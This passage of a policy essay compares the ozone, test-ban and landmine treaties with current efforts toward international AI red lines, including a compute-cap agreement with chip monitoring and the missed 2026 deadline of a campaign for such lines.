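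Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Negotiators already had a timetable and a group of experts, and they adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The parties also had to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, using the latest science, and they could tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that bound all of them. At their first review they decided to phase out these CFCs.

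Other factors besides the weak Vienna Convention helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. The United States, the largest CFC producer, had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, so it was asking other countries to accept rules close to its own. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and expected to sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

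The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made a similar promise in the partial test ban of 1963, though they set no timetable. They banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. In the preamble, they said they wanted to end all tests and would keep negotiating.

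The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stated the goal of ending all nuclear tests, but governments took another 33 years to open a complete ban for signature. The public had worried mainly about fallout, since parents had read about radioactive strontium in milk. Once the tests moved underground, fallout dropped sharply, and so did public pressure for a complete ban. The United States carried out roughly 700 more tests, about twice as many as it had before the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, still isn't in force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

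This is the sceptics' strongest example, though it doesn't entirely support them. The treaty spared millions of people from further fallout, and the three governments might well have failed to agree on a full ban if they had rejected a partial one. Scientists also made progress without waiting for a political agreement on a full ban. From 1976 an international group of seismologists worked out how countries could share seismic data to detect underground tests, and ran trials of the system. When governments negotiated in the 1990s, much of the technical work on verification was already done. The AI safety institutes' joint tests could prove useful in the same way, even if they change little now.

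Negotiations on landmines took another route, which began in the same forum as the talks on autonomous weapons. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them, which many governments thought inadequate. At a conference in Ottawa that October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

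Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and others formed a core group, backed by a large coalition of campaigners. They negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty.

Here the weak protocol helped mainly because it fell so clearly short of a ban that disappointed governments left the consensus forum. The resulting treaty has reduced the trade in mines and led its parties to destroy tens of millions of them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty can achieve a great deal without the main military powers, but their neighbors can still find it hard to remain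 in it.

### Which of these conditions does AI share?

The partial agreements that led to treaties had a few things in common. Someone had scheduled the next meeting and specified what it should produce. The parties could measure what they wanted to limit. The willing governments could proceed without unanimity, and they had enough influence over the problem to make this worthwhile.

| Case | Next step | Measurement | Who could go ahead |
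|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Protocol talks with a 1987 target, then regular reviews | Production and trade in known chemicals | The largest producers, with trade limits on outsiders |
| Partial test ban | A promise to continue, with no date | Easy above ground, disputed below | Three nuclear powers, without France or China |
| Landmines | A signing conference in December 1997 | Mines that inspectors can see and count | A majority, without the largest military powers |
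| Autonomous weapons | An instrument by 2028, of uncertain legal status | Hard, because software can decide who is in control | Nobody, within the convention |
| Frontier AI | Talks on common understandings in 2027 | Computing power roughly; dangerous abilities less well | Willing governments, most without frontier developers |

AI most resembles the ozone case in how concentrated its industry is. A few companies train frontier models, and even fewer supply the chips. Governments that controlled the chip supply could pressure countries outside an agreement, much as the parties to the ozone treaty did through trade. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI developer that gives up a dangerous capability may have nothing equally profitable to sell, so it has less reason to welcome a limit.

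Measurement is less advanced for AI than it was for CFCs. A tonne of CFCs is the same in every country, but two safety institutes testing the same AI agent measured its success rate at 58% and 35%. Computing power is easier to measure but only a rough guide to danger.

Stricter release rules for AI could have an effect similar to that of the test ban, which moved nuclear testing underground. If the rules ended the incidents that frighten the public but left internal research alone, pressure for a treaty might fall while the most serious risks grew. Reporting rules that cover internal use are a partial remedy because they would keep those risks visible.

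A treaty among willing countries, like the landmine ban, would suit some red lines much better than others. When a country gives up its mines, its own farmers and children are safer whatever its neighbours do. A ban on social scoring or mass surveillance works similarly, since each government that joins protects its own population. But if forty countries without frontier developers banned recursive self-improvement, the work would continue in California and China. A ban of that kind has to include the United States or China, and preferably both.

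The majority for AI rules is also smaller than the one on autonomous weapons. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. The draft concerned the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, not red lines, so a government could oppose it and still favour strict limits. Even so, the 163 governments that support action on autonomous weapons may not vote together on frontier AI.

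### What would treaty advocates settle for?

Most red-line campaigners don't reject partial steps, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* seeks an agreement that builds on them. Its organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the "lowest common denominator" on which rival governments can agree.

The outcome in Geneva is a reason to treat that argument with some care. Løvold also uses the phrase "lowest common denominator" to describe what went wrong there, when a consensus rule turned broad support for new law into a non-binding minimum. Rivals may well share an interest in preventing an engineered pandemic, and the 2024 nuclear statement shows they can agree on a narrow prohibition. But the lowest common denominator depends on which governments are negotiating, and if every government has a veto, they can end up agreeing on little more than the word "elaborate".

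Campaigners on autonomous weapons have become less patient. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told reporters that the outcome was "pushing the can down the road". Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines. The 76 governments that support the rolling text could bring an earlier, stronger version to those negotiations, so their years of work wouldn't be wasted.

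The most ambitious proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to end in disaster unless governments stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, perhaps for decades.

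Their agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. According to Scher and colleagues, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit. People could still use existing models trained above the limit.

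Verification would depend on monitoring AI chips. Governments would locate existing chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which are high-end Nvidia chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and medium-sized companies. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Since better algorithms can make up for less computing power, the agreement would also ban some AI research.

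Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and investors would lose money. They also accept that it creates some paths to authoritarian rule. They still think it is better than racing, because they believe developers are not on track to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) before someone builds superintelligence. A 10% chance of human extinction, which they say many experts consider plausible, would far exceed any risk governments accept from nuclear power.

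The conclusion follows fairly easily if the risk is that high and the agreement would greatly reduce it, but both premises are open to dispute. Scher and colleagues say they don't fully defend the first in their paper, and the second depends on governments detecting secret projects for decades while algorithms improve. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten thousand, or who thinks chip inspections would gradually lead to surveillance, could reasonably prefer to continue with better safeguards.

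Even these authors admit that the political will for a full agreement doesn't exist, and they propose a staged plan that starts from present conditions and builds up to one. They also think delay is risky, because chips will spread and fewer of them may eventually be enough. By their reasoning, partial steps are most valuable when they keep a later treaty possible. Another statement of principles would not do this, but a register of large chip clusters would, because inspectors could use it from the first day of an agreement.

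### The case against any treaty

Some governments and researchers don't see partial measures as steps towards a treaty. In the Geneva talks, the United States and Russia have long argued that the laws of war already cover every weapon, so new rules are unnecessary or at least premature. On civilian AI, the Trump administration accepts talks and warnings between governments but objects to global governance. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued in a 2023 paper that global controls on AI would be unworkable and that flexible, non-binding standards would work better.

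The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. The convention had no inspections, so countries that complied gave up these weapons without a way to check whether others had done the same. A treaty on AI capabilities without inspections could fail in the same way, with honest developers slowing down while others only pretend to.

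Opponents also have a point that treaties are slow to change. Companies rewrite their safety frameworks several times a year, whereas amending a treaty can take a decade. By 2030, a limit that made sense in 2026 might ban harmless software or miss dangerous software.

Both objections apply more to badly designed treaties than to treaties in general. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone can tighten its existing limits without ratifying a new text. The alternatives also have weaknesses that a treaty could address. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its competitors hadn't made one, and voluntary standards can't easily solve that problem. National laws can solve it within one country, but legislators then worry about competitors in other countries.

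The opponents' position also matters for how campaigners present partial agreements. The United States agreed to an incident channel with China, probably in part because nobody presented it as the beginning of a treaty. Campaigners who describe every modest measure as a first step towards international control may lose governments that would have accepted it for its own sake, but describing it as sufficient gives those governments an excuse to stop there.

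### What a missed deadline does to a campaign

The Global Call's deadline will pass on 31 December with no agreement and no negotiations. No government will have broken a promise, because none signed the appeal. This limits the damage to relations between states, but it also means the campaigners will bear most of the embarrassment.

Deadlines put more pressure on some governments than on others. On the last night in Geneva, the majority wanted a result and Russia was willing to go without one, so the majority made the concessions as time ran out. In Oslo in 1997, the pressure fell on the United States, which had to accept the text or be left out because the other governments were going to finish the treaty regardless. A deadline is therefore most useful when the willing governments can go ahead without the rest. Otherwise it mostly helps those that are happy with no agreement.

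Negotiations can still produce a treaty after missing a deadline. In 2007 governments gave themselves two years to agree on a new climate deal, but the Copenhagen summit of 2009 ended with a short accord that the conference didn't formally adopt. Many people thought the process was finished. In 2011 governments set a new deadline of 2015, and that December they adopted the Paris Agreement. It came six years late, and governments settled for softer terms that let each country choose its own target for cutting emissions. AI companies' thresholds have the same weakness, since each company chooses its own.

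The campaign's deadline has probably done some good already. It gave more than 300 prominent people a reason to sign at the same time and reporters a date to write about. Those benefits won't disappear in January. But officials who ignored the first deadline faced no consequences, so a second one set by the campaigners would carry less weight, particularly if it came with no host, no draft and no government committed to it.

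If an organisation that has spent fifteen months asking for an agreement by the end of 2026 called the Paris Declaration a first success, it would also be telling governments that a text with no shared risk limits was enough. The announcement would be tempting, since donors and volunteers might welcome it. The landmine campaigners did better in 1996, when they treated the new protocol as a failure and looked for a government willing to host something stronger.
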